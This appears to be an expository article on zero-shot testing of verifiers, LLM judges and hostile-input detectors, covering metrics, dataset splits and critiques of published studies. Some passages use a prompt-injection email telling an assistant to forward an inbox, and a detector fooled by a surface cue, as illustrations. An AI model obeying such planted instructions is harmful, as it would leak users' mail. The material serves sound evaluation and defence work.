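# Zero-shot evaluation of verifiers and judges: held-out datasets, unavailable test splits and missing baseline results

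## Verifiers, judges and the data they are tested on

An evaluator is a model that scores or labels the inputs or outputs of other models. Developers use evaluators to check whether a generated sentence agrees with its source, grade answers, pick the better of two responses, and catch hostile input before it reaches a system. Researchers measure an evaluator's errors by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust. In a zero-shot test, they use a dataset that nobody used to train the evaluator, choose between versions of it, or adjust its settings. They run such tests because a good score on familiar data often doesn't carry over to new data.

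### Three evaluators at work

A verifier decides whether a claim or an answer is correct, or whether given evidence supports it. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of the same name, gives an example based on an interview transcript. One speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labor problems as factors outside their control. The other accepts that excuse for weather but rejects it for labor. A language model's summary states that some airlines call both factors uncontrollable but that experts disagree. The transcript does not support this, because the second speaker accepted the excuse for weather. The claim contains four smaller facts, and a verifier has to connect remarks by both speakers to find the unsupported one. It outputs 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it is not.

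The standard here is whether a text agrees with its source document, not whether it is true. *TRUE* (2022), which compares fact-checking methods on 11 datasets, defines a text as consistent if all its factual content agrees with the text it is based on, regardless of outside knowledge.

A judge is a language model, prompted or fine-tuned, that grades a response or picks the better of two. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the second task as

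(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

where Q is a question, R₁ and R₂ are candidate responses, C is an optional written explanation and V is the verdict. In one of their experiments the questions were Olympiad-style math problems. Each pair joined a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so that every comparison had a right outcome.

A detector labels each input "malicious" or "benign" before the model reads it. For example, it might screen the emails that an assistant summarizes for its owner. One email might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model reading it.

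Papers follow this division loosely when naming their evaluators. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves "verifier" for something that confirms correctness in detail, unlike a judge, which forms an overall opinion. Yet the paper's own verifier is a prompted language model that scores two attempts side by side, which most people would call judging. Reward models are also evaluators. They score responses, and a training procedure then pushes another model toward higher-scoring ones.

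### How an evaluator's errors spread

A model trained against an evaluator learns to produce whatever the evaluator scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. In filtering, a wrong verdict keeps a bad text or discards a good one, and if the texts are training data, the error passes into the next model. When a system makes many attempts at a task and keeps one, the extra attempts help only as far as the evaluator can identify the good ones. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a coding benchmark, and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks, but a system can benefit from this only if its evaluator can pick out the successful attempt. Standard judges, which give coarse whole-number grades, produced ties in 27% of comparisons on this benchmark, leaving no basis for choosing between the tied attempts.

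Errors also distort measurements, in a way that simple algebra can describe. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a judge that counts how often a model does something, for instance break a safety rule. Let x be the true rate of violations. The judge flags a share TPR of the real violations (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of the harmless responses (the false positive rate). The rate it reports is

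y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

and if two models differ by Δx in truth, the judge reports a difference of

Δy = (TPR − FPR) · Δx.

A judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of harmless responses therefore shrinks a true gap of ten points to six. The derivation holds only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models' responses, which is not a safe assumption. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on answers from weaker models did worse on answers from stronger ones. If the error rates differ, the reported gap can also be distorted in ways that no single scaling factor describes.

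### Meta-evaluation and the three splits

Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluator against trusted labels. For factual consistency, these labels come from human annotators, whose judgments are combined into a single label by rules that differ between datasets. An evaluator's score therefore depends partly on the rule used. *TRUE* counts a summary from the SummEval dataset as consistent only if every expert annotator gave it five out of five for consistency, while for the MNBM dataset it requires only a majority of three annotators.

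Earlier studies of fact-checking methods mostly measured whether a method's scores tracked human ratings at the level of whole systems. A method can do well on this measure and still be too unreliable on individual texts to be used for filtering them. *TRUE* therefore compares the method's verdict with the label for each example.

Dataset makers commonly divide labelled data into three splits. The training split is for fitting the model's parameters. The validation split, or development set, is for making choices, such as which saved version of the model to keep, which prompt to use, or how high a score must be to count as a "yes". The test split is only for computing the final score.

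Keeping validation and test data separate matters because choosing is a mild form of fitting. If someone tries twenty prompts and keeps the best one, its score on the items used to choose it reflects both quality and luck. For datasets with both splits, *TRUE* tuned the cut-off on the development set and then measured accuracy on the test set.

*MiniCheck* created its own validation and test halves for four of the ten datasets in its benchmark, and kept responses to the same query in the same half. A purely random split could have separated them, so that anyone tuning on the validation half would have used items closely related to those in the test half. Even with this precaution, the two halves still share sources, annotators and instructions, so a good test score is stronger evidence about performance on similar items than on other data.

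### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and ROC AUC

Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label. It suits pairwise judging, where, as Collot and colleagues point out, the labels are balanced by construction. It misleads when one label is much more common than the other. The share of consistent texts in the *TRUE* datasets runs from 10.2% in MNBM to 81.6% in SummEval, so a program that always answered "inconsistent" would be 89.8% accurate on MNBM and 18.4% accurate on SummEval.

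Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positive items and the accuracy on negative items:

balanced accuracy = ½ · [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

True positives (TP) and false negatives (FN) are the positive items the evaluator got right and wrong, and true negatives (TN) and false positives (FP) are the same for negative items. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which violate a safety policy. The first two rows of the table show their judges, and the last shows a hypothetical judge that labels every response safe.

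| Judge | Violations caught (TP) | Violations missed (FN) | Safe responses passed (TN) | Safe responses flagged (FP) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 20 | 784 | 133 | 84.7% | 80.7% |
| B | 47 | 36 | 848 | 69 | 89.5% | 74.6% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 83 | 917 | 0 | 91.7% | 50.0% |

For judge A, balanced accuracy is ½ · (63/83 + 784/917) = ½ · (0.759 + 0.855) = 0.807. Accuracy ranks the useless judge first, B second and A last, and balanced accuracy reverses that order. The factor TPR − FPR in the algebra above equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so a true ten-point gap between two models would show up as about six points under A and about five under B.

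Whether A is the better judge still depends on how it is used. As a filter on these 1,000 responses, A would block 63 violations and 133 harmless responses, while B would block 47 violations and 69 harmless responses. An operator for whom false alarms are a serious problem could reasonably choose B. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight, which suits the comparison of models but may not suit other uses.

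Collot and colleagues also simulated the choice of a judge 100,000 times, with three candidate judges and five models to rank in each round. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of rounds, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. An advantage for balanced accuracy is plausible, but its size is hard to generalize to practice. The simulation drew each judge's true and false positive rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so it included many judges that were worse than a coin toss, which few people would consider using.

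Many evaluators produce a score rather than a yes or no. A decision threshold turns the score into an answer, and balanced accuracy depends on where that threshold is set. ROC AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) equivalently defines it as the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties broken by a coin toss. ROC AUC is undefined if a dataset has only positives or only negatives.

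AUC measures how well a verifier's scores rank supported claims above unsupported ones, so it can be high even when the verdicts at a fixed threshold are useless. For example, a verifier might give two supported claims scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three unsupported claims 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The supported claim has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the balanced accuracy happens to be 0.83 as well. If all five scores were halved, as might happen on a dataset of longer documents, the AUC would stay the same, but every score would be below 0.5. The verifier would then label every claim unsupported, and its balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5.

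Neither metric corrects for how hard a dataset is. The best model in *MiniCheck*, MiniCheck-FT5, had a balanced accuracy of 86.2% on one of the benchmark's ten datasets (REVEAL) and 59.0% on another (ExpertQA), with the same threshold throughout. GPT-4 had nearly the same spread, from 87.8% to 59.2%. A verifier's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset produced it, which is a large part of the reason to test on datasets the developers never used.

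### From unseen classes to unseen datasets

The term "zero-shot" originally had a narrower meaning. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, imagined an agent that receives a description of a problem and attempts it with few or no examples. Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, used "zero-shot" for a classifier that must predict classes left out of its training set, using stored facts about those classes. For example, a system trained to recognize horses and given a description of zebras as striped horses can in principle label a zebra without having seen one before.

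By 2017 the label "zero-shot" had become unreliable. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) reviewed the image-recognition literature in *Zero-Shot Learning* and found flawed protocols among the published results. They argued that tuning a method's settings on the test classes breaks the zero-shot assumption, and that so does borrowing image features from a network whose training included those classes, because extracting features is part of training. The second point applies widely, since nearly every current evaluator starts from a model that somebody else trained.

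The shift to datasets came with CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used "zero-shot" in a broader sense, to mean generalization to unseen datasets, which they treated as a stand-in for unseen tasks. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. It had, however, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, which the researchers gathered to cover as many visual concepts as they could. So although the dataset was new to the model, object categories such as dogs and cranes surely were not. Radford and colleagues conceded that on datasets that correspond to no clear real-world task, the test measures robustness to a change in the data more than generalization to a new task.

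In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model called FLAN to follow instructions, using 62 datasets grouped into twelve clusters by task type. They counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster it belonged to, so they had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested. This was stricter than the rule in some earlier studies, which called a task unseen if the same dataset was absent from training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) took a similar approach with a model called T0, holding out every dataset of four tasks.

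Wei and colleagues reported FLAN's average over several prompts, but for their main result, that FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, they used the prompt that did best on each dataset's development set. The T0 researchers chose not to select prompts this way because, they argued, it leaks information from the evaluation data. They selected their final model using only validation splits of the training datasets. For the held-out tasks, they mostly reported scores on validation splits rather than test splits.

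Research on verifiers and judges has inherited the broad sense of "zero-shot" and the disagreements about it. A zero-shot score can mean that the items, the whole dataset or the type of task was new to the evaluator, and it may or may not allow the use of labels to choose a prompt or threshold. The first step is therefore to define what must be unseen. Test labels are often unavailable, so a validation split has to be used instead, as it was for T0. How well it substitutes for a test split depends on what else it has been used for. Results tables can also lack a usable score for some systems on some datasets, and these gaps can change which system has the higher average. On the ten datasets in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 averages 75.3% and MiniCheck-FT5 averages 74.7%. Without its ExpertQA result, MiniCheck-FT5 would average 76.4% on the other nine, which is higher than GPT-4's average on all ten.

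## What must be unseen for a test to be zero-shot

Researchers use "zero-shot" in two ways that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they mean that a prompt gives a language model instructions but no worked examples. At other times they mean that they tested a verifier on a dataset that was not in its training data.

A model can be zero-shot in the first way even if it was trained on a similar task. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) asked FLAN-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, whether summaries agreed with their source articles. Google had already fine-tuned the model on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, which is close to checking a summary. On 1,431 labelled summaries, accuracy was 93.6% with no examples in the prompt, 93.2% with two examples, and 93.8% with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Gekhman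 and colleagues suggest that the earlier NLI training made the examples unnecessary.

Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, used the term in the second way. They trained a verifier on one fact-checking dataset and tested it on another, without any training examples from the second.

### What can be new to an evaluator

Even in the second sense, a test can be new in some respects and familiar in others.

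| Layer | It is new if training contained no |
|---|---|
| Item | copy of this claim, response or pair |
| Question or source document | other item about the same question or document |
| Writer | text by the model or person that wrote the response |
| Dataset | item from the same collection, with its sources, annotators and labelling rules |
| Format or rubric | verdicts of the same kind, such as choices between two responses, or under the same criteria |

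These layers can vary separately. A new dataset may reuse old articles, and a new response may answer an old question. Keeping a dataset away from the evaluator's developers addresses only the fourth row. The evaluator may still have been exposed to the source documents, the writers or the format.

### Questions and responses as two distributions

Singh and colleagues give a formal treatment of two of these layers, the question and the writer. They describe the input to a pairwise judge as a draw from

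X = Q × R × R

where Q is a distribution of questions and R is a distribution of responses. Q covers subject matter and difficulty. R covers whatever marks the responses of particular models, such as their style, ability and quirks. Training and testing each have their own version:

X_train = Q_train × R_train × R_train

X_test = Q_test × R_test × R_test

An experimenter can then change R and keep Q fixed, or the other way round. The product sign is a simplification, because each response depends on the question it answers.

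To vary R, Singh and colleagues sorted nine language models into a weak group and a strong group, which also roughly separates older models from newer ones. Each model answered every question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 Olympiad-style math problems, the weak models were right in 17–26% of attempts and the strong ones in 42–50%. On MMLU-Pro, 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to psychology, the ranges were 34–43% for the weak models and 56–69% for the strong ones. On each dataset, any cutoff between the two ranges would produce the same groups.

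The weak and strong sets contained pairs of right and wrong answers to exactly the same questions, and no judge trained on responses by its own base model. The three base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. For the training data, GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair, and the known answers showed which were right. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the judge to imitate the right judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught it to prefer a right judgment to a wrong one. The third recipe combined SFT and DPO.

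A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the right response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Write J_weak for a judge trained on weak responses, J_strong for one trained on strong responses, and Acc_weak and Acc_strong for accuracy on the two kinds of test responses. The two main measures are

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

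FutureProof compares one judge's results on two test sets, while RefreshAdvantage compares two judges on one test set. The table gives both metrics for DeepScaleR in percentage points, calculated from the raw scores on questions absent from training. The last two columns show how accuracy differed between questions the judge had trained on and questions it had not.

| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | Unseen minus seen questions, weak responses | Unseen minus seen questions, strong responses |
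|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | −3.0 | – | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −4.2 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| | SFT + DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −4.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | None | −4.7 | – | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | −4.6 | −5.5 |
| | SFT + DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | −4.7 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | None | −2.7 | – | −0.3 | +0.3 |
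| | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −4.7 | −2.4 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −8.0 | −9.4 |
| | SFT + DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −5.5 | −10.2 |

Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, but so did the untrained models. On average the trained judges lost 3.6 points and the untrained models 3.5. Singh and colleagues take the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalize to newer models, but the untrained models had no judge training that could have made weak responses more familiar. FutureProof therefore seems to mostly reflect that strong responses are harder to judge, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are less obvious.

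RefreshAdvantage, which averages 4.1 points, is better evidence that the writer matters, because the test pairs stay the same and only the training changes. If some of this advantage arose because strong responses are better training material for any purpose, the judges trained on them should also have done better on weak responses, but they did 1.1 points worse on average. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, chance can easily move a single difference by two points, so the averages are more reliable than any one row.

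Singh and colleagues' raw scores don't support two of their conclusions. The largest gain, 7.6 points, belongs to Ministral-8B with SFT and DPO combined. The paper credits it to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from fresh data, but under DPO alone the two models gained almost the same amount. Singh and colleagues also used DPO to train judges further on strong responses after they had been trained on weak ones. On unseen questions, this recovered 3.3 of the 7.0 points for Llama, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral-24B, and nothing for Ministral, yet the paper concludes that it mostly removed the need to retrain from scratch.

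The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. For the two base models with scores on that dataset, FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4 points. The effect of an unfamiliar writer depends on the subject, so a result for math problems may not hold for general knowledge.

### A seen question with new responses

The last two columns of the table are relevant when a judge has trained on some responses to a set of questions and is tested on freshly sampled responses to the same questions. Many people would call this a fair test, since every item is new.

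A test that reuses training questions is not zero-shot at the level of the question, and the difference in scores is large. On DeepScaleR, trained judges scored higher on seen questions than on unseen ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, with an average gap of 4.9 points across all 18. The gap for untrained models was only 0.3 points, so the seen questions were not simply easier. On MMLU-Pro, trained judges scored 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on unseen questions.

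A likely explanation is that the judge memorized answers. Every training pair included a correct response, which the training verdict identified. A judge that has learned that the answer to a problem is 12 can pick out a new response ending in 12 without evaluating the reasoning. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit the larger drops for Mistral-24B, which probably has more capacity to memorize.

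SFT usually produced the smallest drops, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it generalizes best. But the SFT judges had learned less to begin with. For Mistral-24B on strong responses, the judge trained with the combined recipe fell from 81.3% to 71.1% on unseen questions, but it still scored much higher than the SFT judge, which fell from 50.1% to 47.7%.

A score on seen questions is useful if the judge will face the same questions again, as when a company grades each new model on a fixed list. It overstates how well the judge will do on other questions. The study's unseen questions came from the same two collections as the seen ones and used the same pairwise format, so it did not test new datasets or [changed grading formats](#).

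### Synthetic summaries of familiar news

Gekhman and colleagues built training data that make a harder case. They fine-tuned five summarization models of different sizes on XSum, a collection of news articles with very short summaries. These models then summarized articles from another news collection, CNN/DailyMail, and FLAN-PaLM labelled the summaries as consistent or inconsistent, which gave about 1.4 million examples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter verifier on these examples and ANLI, a human-written NLI dataset. Its average ROC AUC on the five summarization datasets in *TRUE* was 87.8, compared with 82.7 for the same model trained on ANLI alone and 84.9 for FLAN-PaLM.

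The model was trained without human labels from these five datasets, so they are new in the ordinary sense. But SummEval and QAGS-C consist of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, as does part of FRANK, and the model was trained on articles of the same kind. Gekhman and colleagues used only articles from CNN/DailyMail's training split, so the individual test articles are new if the test sets drew on other splits. They also used CNN/DailyMail to choose the final model, keeping the checkpoint that did best on a set of labelled summaries of its articles.

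They measured the effect of this familiarity in a controlled comparison. They took 100,000 examples from each of five methods for making synthetic training data, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles, and tested separately on summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. The table shows average ROC AUC for the 11-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | CNN/DailyMail articles | XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
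| ANLI alone | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| ANLI + DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| ANLI + FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| ANLI + FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| ANLI + Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| ANLI + TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 |

Falsesum makes its false examples by altering human-written summaries. On CNN/DailyMail articles, it performed as well as TrueTeacher, and both improved on ANLI alone by nearly seven points. On XSum articles, Falsesum lowered the verifier's score by almost ten points compared with using no synthetic data, while TrueTeacher raised it by one point. A test on only CNN/DailyMail, the familiar kind of article, would have missed this difference.

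The XSum test is not entirely new for TrueTeacher either. Its summarization models were trained on XSum, so the verifier was trained on many summaries in that style, though of other articles. This may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of TrueTeacher's advantage. Gekhman and colleagues also kept Falsesum's altered summaries, which did not come from models trained on XSum, and replaced only the labels with FLAN-PaLM's. The average over all five datasets rose from 80.8 to 85.3, close to TrueTeacher's 86.4.

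So the scores on CNN/DailyMail articles measure how well the verifier handles new summaries of a familiar kind of news. The XSum scores are a better test of transfer, but only to another news collection whose summary style the verifier partly knew.

### Synthetic data meant to cover everything

In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid depending on any one source. A language model wrote short texts in 38 domains, including recipes, legal documents and song lyrics. A second model, tuned on the existing NLI dataset MNLI, added a statement about each text and a label for whether the statement followed from it. The resulting dataset, GNLI, has about 685,000 examples. Hosseini and colleagues describe all 11 datasets in *TRUE* as unseen.

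That is correct for the datasets, but much less so for the domains. Wikipedia and news are both among the 38 domains, and *TRUE* describes six of its datasets as using text from Wikipedia and the other five as using news. The *TRUE* score can therefore show whether broad synthetic training carries over to other people's examples and labelling rules, but not how the verifier would do on kinds of text that the synthetic data doesn't cover.

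The results on that narrower question are good, especially for small models. A 60-million-parameter model averaged 72.1 when trained on GNLI, compared with 65.2 when trained on the best single existing dataset. An 11-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 with GNLI and 83.7 with the best single existing dataset, but a mixture of three existing datasets did about as well as GNLI, at 85.7.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained the large model on the TrueTeacher data, and it averaged 88.1. They say this result is expected because Gekhman and colleagues collected those data specifically for checking factual consistency. Both models are zero-shot on *TRUE* at the dataset level, but one was trained on almost exactly the task in five of the datasets. Comparing their *TRUE* averages therefore partly measures how close each model's training was to the test.

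Small differences on a single dataset mean little here. Three groups trained an 11-billion-parameter model of the same family on ANLI and tested it on QAGS-C, which has only 235 summaries. Their ROC AUC scores were 89.4, 83.4 and 82.1, so a gap of several points on that dataset could come from the details of a training run.

### Two datasets from one encyclopedia

FEVER and VitaminC are fact-checking datasets built from Wikipedia. Paid workers made FEVER's claims by altering Wikipedia sentences. Annotators wrote VitaminC's claims around edits to Wikipedia pages, so that one version of a sentence supports a claim and a nearly identical version refutes it. A verifier trained on one dataset and tested on the other has not seen the test dataset, but the text still comes from Wikipedia.

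Pan and colleagues ran this test with RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that labeled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label and averages those scores. On VitaminC, the verifier trained on FEVER scored 62.1, and one trained on VitaminC itself scored 86.8. On FEVER, the verifier trained on VitaminC scored 65.3, and the one trained on FEVER scored 89.3. Training on the other dataset therefore lowered scores by about 24 points, even though both datasets use the same encyclopedia.

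Part of the loss may come from the labels. FEVER has no evidence sentences for claims marked "not enough information", so Pan and colleagues used a retrieval system to find some. In VitaminC, annotators wrote such claims with the evidence in front of them, so the label covers different situations in the two datasets. When Pan and colleagues dropped this label and kept only supported and refuted claims, the verifier trained on VitaminC reached 94.5 on FEVER. Scores tend to be higher with two labels than with three, but a rise of 29 points suggests that the verifier could handle much of FEVER's content and did poorly on the third category.

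They also made two versions of FEVER with the same claims, one with single sentences as evidence and the other with whole paragraphs, and reported transfer between the two alongside their other transfer results. The test claims are new to the verifier but come from the same dataset as the training claims. Even so, the verifier trained on sentences scored 55.6 on paragraphs, compared with 85.6 for one trained on paragraphs. This 30-point loss is larger than the loss from moving between FEVER and VitaminC with evidence of similar length. Whether a test uses a "new dataset" is therefore a poor guide to how different it is from the training data.

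The FEVER and VitaminC scores are evidence of transfer between annotation projects that both use Wikipedia. They provide little evidence about performance on scientific papers or health news. They may also overstate how well a verifier handles new data, because some VitaminC examples are revisions of FEVER examples. Whether [copied or reworked items](#) inflate a score depends on the particular items.

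### Keeping several layers apart

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) trained verifiers to judge a claim from a language model's internal activity, without looking anything up. The training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. They split the questions so that no entity or question template appeared in both training and test. They then added eight other datasets, with claims produced by people, simple rules and several language models.

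With Llama 3.1-8B, the trained method INTRA had a ROC AUC of 89.3 on the PopQA test claims, compared with 72.8 for the same model prompted for a verdict with ten examples. On the other eight datasets, INTRA averaged 76.2 and the prompted model 74.9, so the advantage of training shrank from 16.5 points to 1.3. The PopQA test had new entities and new question templates, which removed some shortcuts, but its claims still came from the same collection, writer and labelling procedure as the training claims.

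Vazhentsev and colleagues also suggest that researchers may overfit while designing a method. If a field keeps reusing a few datasets, people will develop ideas that happen to work on them, even when each new model trains on something else. Vazhentsev's team suspects this has happened with several datasets of simple rule-made claims, and points to a method that scored 99.9 on one of them, about which city is in which country, and far lower on most others. This is weak evidence, because the dataset is also easy. A method with no training, which measures the probability the language model assigns to the sentence, scored 95.8 on it.

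## The argument for holding out whole datasets

Researchers who keep whole datasets out of training rely on three premises:

1. An evaluator in use meets data unlike its training data.
2. A test split from a training dataset rewards cues that identify the dataset.
3. A score on one unseen dataset predicts scores on others.

If evaluators are used on unfamiliar data and ordinary test splits reward the wrong cues, scores on those splits are too high. But a score on a held-out dataset is a useful replacement only if it predicts performance on other datasets, and that premise has the weakest support of the three.

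### Unfamiliar data, and users who have their own

The drop in performance caused by a change in data is easiest to measure when the sources are separate institutions. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of model to recognize heart conditions from electrical recordings, using five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained each model on one source at a time, estimated its AUC by cross-validation, and then tested it on the other four sources. Cross-validation splits the data into equal parts and tests on each part after training on the rest. The cross-validation estimate was higher than the average result on the new sources in 19 of 20 cases, by up to 13 points.

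Verifiers and judges face a similar change whenever someone replaces the model whose output they check or an attacker tries a new phrasing. In Pan and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, even the best verifier trained on another dataset scored on average 20.8% lower than one trained on the test dataset's own training split.

But some users know what data their evaluator will run on. A company that has labelled a few thousand of its own support emails and wants to screen similar ones needs to know how well a detector works on them, and a score on somebody else's chat logs is of little use for that.

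Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *HIVE*, give a measure of what such a user would lose by relying on transfer. HIVE is a verifier for short answers written by a diffusion language model, which refines a whole answer over many steps. The verifier reads the answer and the model's internal states during those steps. Zhao and colleagues trained it and chose the saved version using only TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to two other question sets. They did the same with a verifier that reads only the text. The table compares these with verifiers trained on each test dataset's own training split (ROC AUC, in percent).

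| Verifier | Training data | HotpotQA | NQOpenLike |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE | TriviaQA | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| HIVE | Same dataset as the test | 91.8 | 85.7 |
| Text only | TriviaQA | 82.5 | 75.7 |
| Text only | Same dataset as the test | 89.4 | 83.6 |

Training on the matching dataset added between 5 and 8 points. This probably underestimates the usual loss from transfer, because only the questions changed. The same model wrote all the answers, and the same automatic procedure labelled them. Each result also comes from a single training run.

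So a user with labelled data should test on that data, and the in-domain score is then the relevant one. Training on the data may help less if there is little of it. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, has only 868 training claims. With single sentences as evidence, Pan and colleagues' verifier trained on SciFact had a macro-F1 of 54.3 on that dataset, while the one trained on FEVER's 145,000 claims reached 56.2.

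In-domain testing also requires that the positive and negative examples come from the same stream as the future inputs. If a company takes its benign emails from its own mailbox and its malicious ones from a public collection of attacks, for example, a detector could get a perfect score by telling the two sources apart.

### A perfect score without any skill

Suppose a developer trains a detector on two datasets, one of 1,000 malicious role-play prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules and one of 1,000 benign office emails. The detector learns to answer "benign" if the text begins with "Subject:" and "malicious" otherwise. It makes no mistakes on test splits from these two datasets, so its accuracy, balanced accuracy and ROC AUC are all 1.

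Now the developer tries the detector on 1,000 new emails, half of which contain a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Every email begins with "Subject:", so the detector passes all of them, including the 500 attacks, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. It would also flag every harmless role-play prompt from fiction writers. Larger test splits from the original datasets could not have revealed the problem, because style always predicts the label in those datasets.

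Real datasets are rarely this extreme, but a weaker version of the same cue can account for most of a published score. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 responses in which human annotators marked hallucinations, meaning content that the supplied source does not support. The responses come from three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from a JSON record. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

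Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and it had an AUC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that looks for hallucinations in the model's internal activity, had an AUC of 0.732. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP's AUC was 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, which is worse than chance.

The overall figure can exceed all three because AUC compares many business descriptions with responses from other tasks, and a detector can rank most of those pairs correctly by giving higher scores to anything that involves JSON. The information needed to do this was available, since a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could identify the JSON task with an AUC of 1.0.

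Knowing that business descriptions contain more hallucinations doesn't help anyone decide which of two business descriptions to trust, which is the usual reason for wanting a detector. A service with the same mix of tasks could use that fact, but it wouldn't need a detector to do so.

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied five methods trained or tuned on RAGTruth to answers about Wikipedia passages from another dataset, SQuAD. With LLaMA-2 7B, the AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Three methods trained on SQuAD and tested on all of RAGTruth scored between 0.45 and 0.50. Detection on SQuAD was possible, since a simple classifier trained on it reached 0.69 there.

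Reliance on dataset cues is one likely reason for these results, but the datasets were also labeled differently. People marked the hallucinations in RAGTruth, whereas a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing each one with a reference answer. A detector that had learned one labeling standard perfectly could still score worse on the other.

The study also shows that settings can be as specific to a dataset as trained parameters. With LLaMA-3 8B, ReDeEP's AUC on a third dataset, Dolly, was 0.62 when its settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

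### Leave-one-dataset-out

Testing on a single held-out dataset leaves the result at the mercy of which one the researcher picked. Leave-one-dataset-out gives each dataset a turn:

1. Collect K datasets with compatible labels, and merge any that are really parts of one dataset.
2. Set one dataset aside. Train the evaluator on the other K − 1 datasets, and use only those to choose its settings.
3. Score the evaluator on the dataset set aside.
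4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and report the K scores.

For datasets D₁, …, D_K, the score on dataset i is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the evaluator trained on every dataset except Dᵢ. In the toy example this procedure breaks down, because setting aside either dataset leaves training examples of only one class. It needs enough datasets for both classes to remain in training.

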